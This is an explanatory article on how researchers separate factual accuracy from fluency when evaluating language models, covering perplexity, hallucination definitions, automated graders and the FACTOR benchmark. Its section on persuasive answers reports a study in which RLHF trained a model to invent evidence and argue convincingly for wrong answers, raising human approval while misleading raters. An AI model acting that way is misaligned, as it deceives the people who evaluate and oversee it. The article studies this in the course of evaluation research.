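# Testing whether language model outputs are true or only plausible

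## What separates a true output from a plausible one

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Training rewards likely text, so a model can produce a sentence that reads well but is false, and a reader who doesn't already know the fact can't tell it from a true one. Researchers who test these models therefore try to measure fluency and factual accuracy separately. Fluency is how natural, coherent and well formed a text is, whether or not it is true. Factual accuracy is how well a text's claims match the facts.

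An invented example helps to keep them apart. Suppose that a Norwegian engineer named Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1958, and that a local newspaper once swapped two digits and printed 1985. A model might write any of these sentences about her:

| Version | Sentence | Fluent | True | Agrees with the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and fluent | The Norwegian engineer Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1958. | Yes | Yes | No |
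| False and fluent | The Norwegian engineer Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1962. | Yes | No | No |
| True and clumsy | Bridge the first of Marta Helvig, engineer Norwegian, in 1958 she designed it. | No | Yes | No |
| Faithful to a wrong source | The Norwegian engineer Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1985. | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column concerns faithfulness, which is a text's agreement with a document given to the model. The document may itself be wrong. Three of the four sentences differ only in the year, so a reader can't identify the true one by its style.

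### How a model learns to write

Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For example, after "designed her first bridge in", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

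Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the quantity that pretraining minimises. For texts $x = x_1 x_2 \dots x_n$ drawn from the training data, and a model that assigns probabilities $\hat{p}$, it is the average of

$$-\sum_i \log \hat{p}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

No term in that sum depends on whether $x$ is true. Training on the newspaper article makes its 1985 more probable by the same rule that makes 1958 more probable when the model trains on an accurate biography. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining text has no true/false labels and that the model gets "only positive examples of fluent language". The training text also contains many mistakes and much fiction. Models absorb these too, according to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), without any explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. A statistical argument shows that some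 errors would arise even from error-free text. Models do learn many facts this way, because true statements are common in what people write, but they learn them as likely continuations of text.

The same probabilities yield perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \hat{p}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that assigns each token of a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, equivalent to a uniform choice among four tokens. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text's tokens higher probabilities on average. If a model assigns 1958 and 1962 equal probability, the true and the false Helvig sentences have the same perplexity, and the clumsy true sentence almost certainly has a higher perplexity than both.

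A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers tune it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as more next-token training, this time on pairs of prompts and good responses. Then come ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps:

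1. People rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. The developers combine the rankings where more than one person judged the same output.
3. They use the rankings to build a reward model, a program that gives any output a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected responses themselves.

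Whether truth affects this process depends on what the raters judge and what they know. Coyne points out that developers can ask raters directly whether an output is true. Their answers then record what they believe, and a rater who has never heard of Marta Helvig and does not look her up must judge the sentence mostly by how it reads.

Automatic ratings work better in some subjects than in others. In one reinforcement learning run with about 105,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues compared mathematical answers with reference answers and ran computer code against test cases. Roughly a fifth of the prompts were general chat. For open-ended chat, a second language model scored the quality of each response between 0 and 1 without a reference answer, so nothing would check the date in a biographical sentence.

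Developers can add a check for factual accuracy to the reward used to tune a model. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a verifier model found no contradiction between it and passages retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. This cut the rate of false claims in a model's long answers by 39.3%, which is good evidence that tuning can improve accuracy when the reward contains some information about the world. But Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward a proxy for factual correctness, and the Helvig sentences show why. If none of the retrieved passages mentions her first bridge, the date 1962 contradicts nothing, so a response that includes it can still receive a reward of 1 even if the date is wrong.

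### Faithful, factual, hallucinated

Faithfulness to a source can conflict with factual accuracy. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats *1988* is faithful to the news item but factually wrong, and silently correcting the title makes the summary accurate but unfaithful. Which summary is better depends on what the user wanted.

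One model can be better than another at staying within a supplied document but worse at recalling facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.2% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. On short factual questions answered from memory, the older model scored 63.2% and the newer one 76.4%. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise.

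"Hallucination" broadly means a plausible statement that is false or that the relevant evidence does not support, but benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) narrow the term in different ways. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error. It defines a hallucination as an output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and a factual error as one that conflicts with an external authority on the facts. If the newspaper article were the only text about Helvig in the training data, a model that answered 1985 would be making a factual error but not hallucinating. A model that wrote 1958 when summarising the article would be hallucinating by this definition, even though 1958 is correct.

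Bang and colleagues argue for the split on practical grounds, because facts change and people dispute them, whereas the training data and the input are fixed. The weakness is that outsiders rarely have a model's training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia, which is fairly safe.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single term "hallucination" and makes the assumptions behind it explicit. In its account, every test assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of that world the model can access, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. A claim is then true, false or unknown relative to those choices. For example, 1985 is true if the reference world is the newspaper, but false if it is the engineer's own records. This scheme seems more useful for reading benchmark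 results, because it makes clear that two "hallucination rates" may measure different things.

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, also includes partial cases, in which a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Suppose a model is asked for the year of Helvig's first bridge, which is 1958. Neither "I don't know" nor "1962" is right, but only "1962" is misleading. A test that marks responses only as right or not right would score them the same.

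Calibration is the match between a model's stated or measured confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred dates, about seventy of them will be correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still usually wrong, for example if it guesses at obscure dates with 10% confidence and is right one time in ten.

### Three meanings of "grounded"

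Developers often describe an output as "grounded", and they can mean at least three things by it.

Sometimes "true" means that a supplied document supports the sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for this. A person puts "According to P" in front of the sentence, where P is the document, and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. "According to the newspaper, Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1985" passes. The judgement may take some inference. In one of the paper's examples, a reader works out that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album appeared from a passage that gives only his date of birth and the month of release. Still, the reader has the main evidence at hand, and trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether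 the sentence is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

"Grounded" can also mean that outside evidence, which the grader has to find, supports the sentence. A search for Helvig might turn up her own records, the newspaper, or nothing. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) makes an argument about the limits of this approach that also applies to the bridge. The search could return exactly the same documents whether or not Helvig designed the bridge in 1958. A rule that looks only at the documents would then have to give the same verdict in both cases, so it would either reject the claim when it is true or accept it when it is false. Reading the documents more carefully cannot help, but a guarantee that the records are complete would, and some databases can offer one for some kinds of fact.

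Finally, people use "grounded" to mean true. For open questions about the real world, no test measures this directly. Liu and colleagues concede that such questions have no complete reference world to check against, so a test checks consistency with a stated source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. An answer key is also only evidence of what is true, and it can be wrong. Bang and colleagues inspected a sample of the model-generated reference answers for their benchmark and found that 2.8% were incorrect.

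The exception is a world that the testers build themselves. In chess, a program can check any claim about which piece attacks which, because the answer depends only on the board and the rules. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on this idea, uses chess, grid worlds and computer terminals. The Helvig example works the same way, since 1958 is true by stipulation. However, a model's accuracy about a chessboard may be a poor predictor of its accuracy about the lives of engineers.

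Testers can directly check whether a supplied document supports an output, though readers will sometimes disagree. When they use outside evidence, they can check the output only against what their search returned. In both cases they have to infer whether the output is true, unless they created the world it describes.

### Two requirements on a test

A useful test of factual accuracy must change its score when the truth of a text changes, but not when only the style changes. It must separate 1958 from 1962, even though only two digits differ, and give the fluent and clumsy sentences about 1958 the same score, even though their wording is very different. Perplexity can fail to separate the two dates, and it can give the two sentences about 1958 different scores.

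A sound measure of factual consistency should score a summary higher when its errors are corrected and nearly the same when only its wording changes. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a framework for checking such measures, includes the first requirement among its conditions under the name sensitivity, meaning that the score should track how factual the summary is. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested both requirements in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They paired summaries containing an error with versions that a person had minimally corrected, and they had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword summaries without changing the facts.

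Several measures did not behave that way. Correcting the errors did not meaningfully improve QuestEval's scores. Other measures' scores changed with the corrections, but they changed as much or more with harmless edits, and adding empty phrases could raise them. GPT-4 may have occasionally introduced errors when rewording the text, though the authors think this was rare, and such errors would not explain the gains from empty phrases.

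The most robust measure, a prompt asking another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the summary directly, had a different fault. When the source document contradicted well-known facts, the grader rated a true but unsupported summary above a faithful one in about 3% of cases, compared with an error rate of 0.2% when sources were accurate. Such a grader, asked only whether a summary matches the newspaper, might mark down 1985 because it had 1958 from another source. All of these measures tested faithfulness, so their error rates do not transfer to tests of world knowledge, but the experiment's design does.

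Keeping the score steady when style changes matters most when comparing models, because training changes style for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) followed two small open models through fine-tuning and preference training and had them write short stories, which have no facts to get right, at each stage. When scored by a model from the other family, the stories from the trained versions were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising per token in one case and 24 to 25% in the other.

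Models are increasingly trained on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. This is already routine. For preference training, Ettinger and colleagues used pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. When models in a series learn from the outputs of earlier ones, they can progressively lose parts of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. Rarely mentioned facts, like the date of Helvig's first bridge, could disappear while the prose stays smooth. A test that gives credit for smooth prose could then show steady accuracy from one model to the next even as the facts got worse.

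## Why fluency scores and human preference miss false statements

A model learns grammar and isolated facts from the same text, but can't learn them equally well. Grammatical patterns recur in almost every sentence, whereas the year of Marta Helvig's first bridge may appear once or never. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this difference to derive a lower bound on a model's errors, refining an argument from a 2025 OpenAI preprint. The bound holds even if every training text is true. It also helps explain why a pretrained model's mistakes tend to appear in well-formed sentences.

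### Generating text is harder than judging it

The proof connects generating text to a yes/no test of whether a given text is valid. Any language model assigns a probability to every text, so a tester can use it for this test by counting a high probability as a "yes". A model that does badly on the test must also generate errors.

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Assume that the training distribution $p$ contains no errors. The model's own distribution is $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to $E$.
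2. Build the test. Half of its items are valid texts, as frequent as they are in $p$. The other half are errors, all equally likely.
3. Use the model as the classifier. A text counts as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Call the share of wrong verdicts $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid".

Kalai and colleagues then prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

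where $\delta$ is the gap between the share of training texts above the threshold and the share of the model's own outputs above it.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. First, it can accept an error. Each error has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that weight. Second, it can reject a valid text. If many training texts fall below the threshold and $\delta$ is small, many of the model's outputs must fall below it too. All but a small share of these outputs are errors, because at most $|V|$ valid texts fall below the threshold and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

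The bound is useful only if errors far outnumber valid texts and $\delta$ is small. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the high probabilities up or down would lower the training loss. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns only one threshold. The assumption of error-free training data is unrealistic but harmless here, because false training text should only add errors.

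If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date and gets the valid half of the test wrong, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. Because no date is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The bound puts the error rate at no less than $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

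### Facts that appear once

The training data can be used to estimate how often a model will encounter a person who isn't in it. Suppose the data contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. Alan Turing's estimator uses the share of statements about people who appear only once, here two in ten, as the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so it can only guess. If it gives dates as readily as the training text does, it will be wrong about a fifth of the time.

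In Kalai and colleagues' birthday example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people (in the toy data, half of the people appear once). The unavoidable errors concern people who never appeared, since a model could in principle memorise the dates it saw once.

The full theorem has some correction terms. With $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of them that occur once, then with at least 99% probability

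$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday. The corrections matter for small datasets. With $\text{sr}$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the floor is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday gives no hint about another's, and that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data. Users who ask mostly about obscure people should see more errors.

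Country capitals appear many times in training data, so the theorem's minimum error rate for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Dates that appear only once, in an obituary for example, raise the minimum, and models often get them wrong. References to books and articles don't follow this pattern. Publications are listed on web pages, CVs and in other works' references, so few should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it means that counting the facts that appear once won't predict the error rate for every kind of fact.

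The theorem also doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. OpenAI's preprint describes a trivial system that doesn't. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The bound allows this because the system abstains far more often than its training text does, which makes $\delta$ large. Tuning can make a model abstain more often, although most benchmarks reward guessing.

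The singleton floor covers a model whose only information is its $N$ training examples, so it does not apply to a date that the model can look up with a search tool. But some dates are not online, and search does little to prevent other mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. The argument also treats a long answer as either valid or not, so a biography with one false date counts the same as a biography with ten.

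### What one wrong date does to perplexity

A measure that averages over all the words in a passage, such as perplexity, will hardly change if a fluent model's errors are limited to a few names and dates. Replacing one token in a passage of $n$ tokens with another that is $r$ times less likely raises the perplexity by a factor of only $r^{1/n}$, ignoring any effect on later tokens.

Suppose that a 200-token biography of Helvig has a perplexity of 4 when it gives the correct year, and treat the year as one token:

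| Change to the biography | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None: the correct year, 1958 | 4.00 |
| A false year, half as likely as 1958 | 4.01 |
| A false year, 100 times less likely than 1958 | 4.09 |
| The correct year, but five awkward word choices, each 4 times less likely | 4.14 |
| A false year, twice as likely as 1958 | 3.99 |

Five clumsy words worsen the score more than a date to which the model assigns a very low probability. If the newspaper's misprint, 1985, had spread to other websites, the false biography could easily get the better score, as in the last row.

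Researchers also use perplexity to compare models by how well they predict a reference text known to be correct, but this can mislead too. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to copy a string of bits. They proved that if a model from a broad class of transformers (the usual design for language models) copies one infinite family of strings with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity approaches the perfect score of 1. They then tested a small model of their own and Google's Gemma 3 4B on strings of zeros with a single 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the correct final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexity moved closer to that for a string of zeros alone. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted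 that the string would end early.

Averaging is not the only problem. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that answers yes/no questions with accuracy $a$ and always has the same confidence $c$ in its answer. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.53. One that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a perplexity of 1.84. Lower is better, so a developer choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. Perplexity fairly penalizes overconfidence, but it doesn't measure how many answers are right.

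### People and persuasive answers

Human raters read for meaning, so they may catch errors that an average over tokens hides, but one experiment suggests that preference training can make this harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model built from human judgements.

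Thirty-five paid raters, many of them teachers, writers and editors, checked answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after this training. Each rater saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They did not know which version of the model had written each answer.

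Training the language model with a reward model based on judgements of this same kind of task raised approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct answers. On questions the language model got wrong both before and after this training, raters accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. A general reward model, trained on preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, raised approval by 9.4 points and the raters' error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%.

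The raters did poorly from the start, with an error rate above 40% on a two-way choice. They had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage and would presumably have done better with more time. Smooth prose was only part of what misled them. The trained model had also learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about fluency alone, and the size of the effect in a small model from 2023 reveals little about current ones. But the experiment does show that an ordinary training pipeline can raise human approval without raising accuracy.

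### Fluent reasoning and model graders

Developers now use other models for much of this checking, but those models can be swayed too. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had one model write out its reasoning before answering factual questions. A second model then graded each answer as correct or incorrect, given either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning.

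To isolate the effect of fluency, Tu and colleagues broke up the reasoning with four irrelevant but true sentences, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 91.0% of the answers with the reasoning intact but 61.0% with the extra sentences at the start, about the same as the 63.0% it accepted with no reasoning. The same change lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%.

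The interruptions did not make GPT-4o a better grader, because it accepted far fewer answers than were correct and so must have rejected many correct ones. When the same kind of sentences came at the end of the reasoning, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of answers, so their position mattered too. An irrelevant remark about the Earth's orbit could reasonably make a grader suspect an error in the reasoning, so this tested coherence more than polished wording. Still, the verdicts changed a great deal even though the answers were the same.

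Stronger graders were more selective when they read ordinary, uninterrupted reasoning. The next table covers a separate batch of Qwen3-8B answers, 23.2% of which were right. Each cell gives two percentages of all answers, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Grader | Accepted | Right but rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 3.6% → 1.0% | 38.2% → 65.8% |
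| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 2.6% → 4.0% | 23.4% → 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 2.0% → 5.8% | 34.6% → 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 2.2% → 10.2% | 22.0% → 5.8% |

The reasoning mostly made wrong answers look correct to Qwen3-8B. In one case, the answer named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day video, and the reasoning started by placing the song on the wrong album, then continued coherently from there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly used the reasoning to find mistakes. Its verdicts matched the answer key 84.0% of the time, up from 75.8%, but it also rejected more correct answers.

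This is evidence against the idea that graders simply reward good prose, and newer graders may well do better. However, when the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every grader accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. A grader's resistance to fluent errors seems to depend on how capable the writing model is, so a fixed grader may become less reliable as the models it grades improve. Tu and colleagues also had the graders give their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

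### Scoring fluency on its own

A tester can score fluency separately, telling the scoring model to ignore truth, rather than rely on a grader to ignore style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed prompt for this. The researchers wanted to know whether models they had altered to sound less like AI still wrote readable text.

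The fluency prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score each of two responses from 1 to 5. A 5 means that nothing makes the reader pause, a 4 allows small slips, and a 3 means that problems force the reader to slow down or reread. The prompt excludes relevance, length, formality and creativity from the score, and it also excludes truth: "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." The model scores each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever response comes first.

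One author also scored 60 pairs by hand. The human and model scores favoured the same side in every comparison between types of model, though the human gave more ties. This modestly supports the fluency scores in general, but it does not test whether Claude obeyed the instruction about false claims. Testing that would require pairs of texts that differ only in whether they are true.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some accurate and some with the names, places or dates swapped, and asked for sentences based on them. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the sentences for faithfulness to the list. It scored fluency separately, given only the names and other entities from the list. Sentences based on the swapped facts scored only 0.071 points lower for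 fluency, on a five-point scale, than those based on the accurate facts.

That small loss may not be a reaction to falsehood. The models wrote the two sets of sentences separately, and the odd material may have led to slightly worse writing. They also sometimes corrected the input. For example, when the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. The choice of scoring model made more difference. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the scorer, the loss was 0.198 points, nearly three times as much, but its scores matched human fluency scores less closely than Kimi K3's did. Even Kimi K3's scores were about half a point lower than the human annotators', so they are safer for comparing texts than for describing how fluent any one text is.

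Models can also score higher on faithfulness than on fluency. In Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers, the largest models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness but 3.53 for fluency. A single overall rating would not have shown that these models conveyed the content correctly but in poor Sorbian.

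## Matched true and false statements

A tester can hold fluency roughly constant and vary only the truth of a statement. The tester takes a true sentence, writes false versions of similar length and style, and checks which version gets the highest probability from a language model. If all the versions read equally well, a higher probability for the true one should come mainly from what the model has learned about the subject.

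In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into FACTOR, a procedure that automatically generates test items from a collection of factual documents.

### Building an item

FACTOR builds each item in four steps:

1. Pick one sentence from a document as the true completion. Everything before it in the document is the prefix.
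2. Have a language model (InstructGPT) write versions that contradict the sentence. The model lists its edits before making them, which encourages small changes.
3. Discard any version that a contradiction-detecting model does not flag, and any that GPT-2 Small, an old language model, finds clearly less likely than the original.
4. Keep three false versions, with different kinds of error where possible.

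One of the paper's examples is a sentence about an official named Donne, who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985 after completing an earlier term of office. False versions change 1985 to 1987, replace "became" with "declined the position of", or replace "after" with "before".

Muhlgay and colleagues made 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news articles and 236 from expert answers in fields such as medicine and law. The models they tested had not been trained on these documents, so they had to get each fact from other training text or infer it from the prefix.

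When people checked a sample of the Wikipedia items, 97.6% of the false versions were false and 94.0% were fluent, but about one in eight contradicted itself. For example, if a sentence says a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, a model can reject it without knowing either date. People wrote the true sentences, and a model edited them to make the false ones. Keeping the edits small limits any difference in style but may not remove it.

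### Scoring an item

For a prefix $t$ and a completion $c$ that is $|c|$ tokens long, the score is the mean log-probability per token:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}.$$

An item counts as correct if the true completion scores highest of the four, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The completion with the highest score also has the lowest perplexity. One wrong date barely changes the perplexity of a long passage, but a tiny difference is enough here because the completions are nearly identical and only their ranking matters.

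Suppose that Marta Helvig's first bridge was in the town of Kristiansund, and that a model splits that name into three tokens but "Oslo" into one. With invented probabilities, an item might look like this:

| Completion | Tokens | Total log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| She designed her first bridge, in Kristiansund, in 1958. (true) | 15 | −24.0 | **−1.60** |
| She designed her first bridge, in Kristiansund, in 1962. | 15 | −25.5 | −1.70 |
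| She designed her first tunnel, in Kristiansund, in 1958. | 15 | −27.0 | −1.80 |
| She designed her first bridge, in Oslo, in 1958. | 13 | **−22.1** | −1.70 |

The model gives the false sentence about Oslo a higher total log-probability than the true one, partly because the true sentence has more tokens and each extra token lowers the total. Dividing each total by the sentence's length gives the true sentence the higher score, so the item counts as correct.

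Length normalisation can also cause mistakes. After the first piece of "Kristiansund", the other two are easy to predict, which raises the average. If the bridge had been in Oslo and the model had given the same probabilities, the total would have favoured the true sentence, but the average would have favoured a false one. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports both problems in pairs of sentences that test grammar. Totals favoured shorter sentences, and when averages were used, a model passed some pairs because the correct sentence was longer. Factual pairs have the same problem because names differ in length.

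*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two other corrections. One divides by the number of characters instead of tokens. The other, pointwise mutual information, subtracts the log-probability that the model gives an answer without the question:

$$\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a),$$

where $x$ is the question and $a$ the answer. This helps if "Oslo" scores well only because it is a common word. No correction works best everywhere. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, dividing by characters often gave better results on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but not for every way of training the models. The cleanest solution is to write options with the same number of tokens, as *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) did, because the total and the mean then give the same order.

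True and false statements of equal length can still differ in how common their words are. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability combines how likely its message is with how grammatical it is, so a test of grammar must keep the message nearly fixed. A test of facts must instead vary the message and keep grammaticality fixed, which is harder because a message can be likely for reasons other than truth. For example, a statement that an engineer built a bridge in Oslo may be more probable than one that names Kristiansund, whichever is true, because more engineers have presumably built bridges in Oslo.

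### Preferring a true sentence and writing one

FACTOR accuracy and perplexity usually rank models in the same order, but not always. Muhlgay and colleagues took two models with similar perplexity but different FACTOR scores and tested which did better when writing freely. They gave each model the prefix and the start of the true sentence, up to the point where the true and false versions diverge, and let it continue. People then judged whether the continuation got the fact right, got it wrong or did not mention it. More than half of the continuations did not mention it, and the percentages below exclude them.

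| Measure | GPT-J 6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| FACTOR accuracy on Wikipedia | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Wrote the fact correctly, overall | 24.8% | 38.8% |
| Wrote it correctly after preferring the true sentence | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Wrote it correctly after preferring the false sentence | 10.5% | 4.6% |

The model with slightly worse perplexity but a higher FACTOR score wrote more true claims. The experiment compared only one pair of models, both now very old, but it tested whether FACTOR scores predict how truthfully a model writes, and few benchmarks are checked in this way.

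The table also shows that even when OPT-66B gave the true sentence a higher probability than the false ones, it wrote the fact correctly less than half the time. Each test item includes only a few wrong answers, but a model writing freely can produce any wrong answer. For example, a model that gives 1958 a probability of 5% and every other year a lower one will pass any item about the date, but it will write 1958 only about one time in twenty.

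Models can also be better at giving answers than at ranking them by likelihood. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, models trained to write the label of the right answer were more accurate when they did so than when they ranked the answers by likelihood. A low score on likelihood ranking therefore doesn't prove that a model will answer badly.

*Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) used FACTOR to compare language models with versions fine-tuned for searching documents, and found that the fine-tuned versions were notably worse at picking the true completion. They may have lost knowledge, but some of the drop could come from the change of measure, because the study scored the original models by perplexity and the search models by how well each completion matched the query.

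### The same claim under two headings

A recent revision of the method avoids comparing different sentences. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compare the probability of one sentence under two headings, one that introduces a factual statement and one that introduces a false statement:

$$E(y) = \log q(y \mid \text{factual}) - \log q(y \mid \text{false}),$$

where $y$ is the claim and $q$ the model's probability. A long name or a rare word lowers both terms, so most of its effect cancels. In practice, they divide by length and average over five differently worded pairs of headings.

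One study tested 12 small open models, each in a base and a chat-tuned version, on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. It measured how well each method separated the two kinds of statement using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. In English, the two-heading score reached 0.78 and plain perplexity 0.72. Perplexity probably did that well because the statements were short, so a single wrong word had a large effect on the average. In Hindi, the two methods scored only 0.58 and 0.56.

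When turned into a probability, the two-heading score had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods compared. This advantage came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where the score hardly separated true statements from false ones.

The improvement in separating true from false statements is modest. Asking the model whether a statement is true, and comparing its probabilities for "true" and "false", did about as well across all the languages (0.694, against 0.689 for the two headings). Chat tuning also lowered the two-heading score, from 0.74 for base models to 0.65 for tuned models in their usual chat format. This drop could mean that the tuned models have lost facts, or only that their probabilities have become less informative.

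All of these methods require the probability a model assigns to a text the tester chooses, which companies often hide for closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranked answers by likelihood for open models but had to use generated answers for closed models, so the test was effectively different for the two groups. Likelihood comparison works best for open models and models that researchers train themselves, as in experiments on recursive training.

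### Questions built on misconceptions

FACTOR's false sentences are arbitrary edits, whereas *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for falsehoods that the training text makes likely. Its 817 questions are about things that people often get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and superstition. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model's output was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

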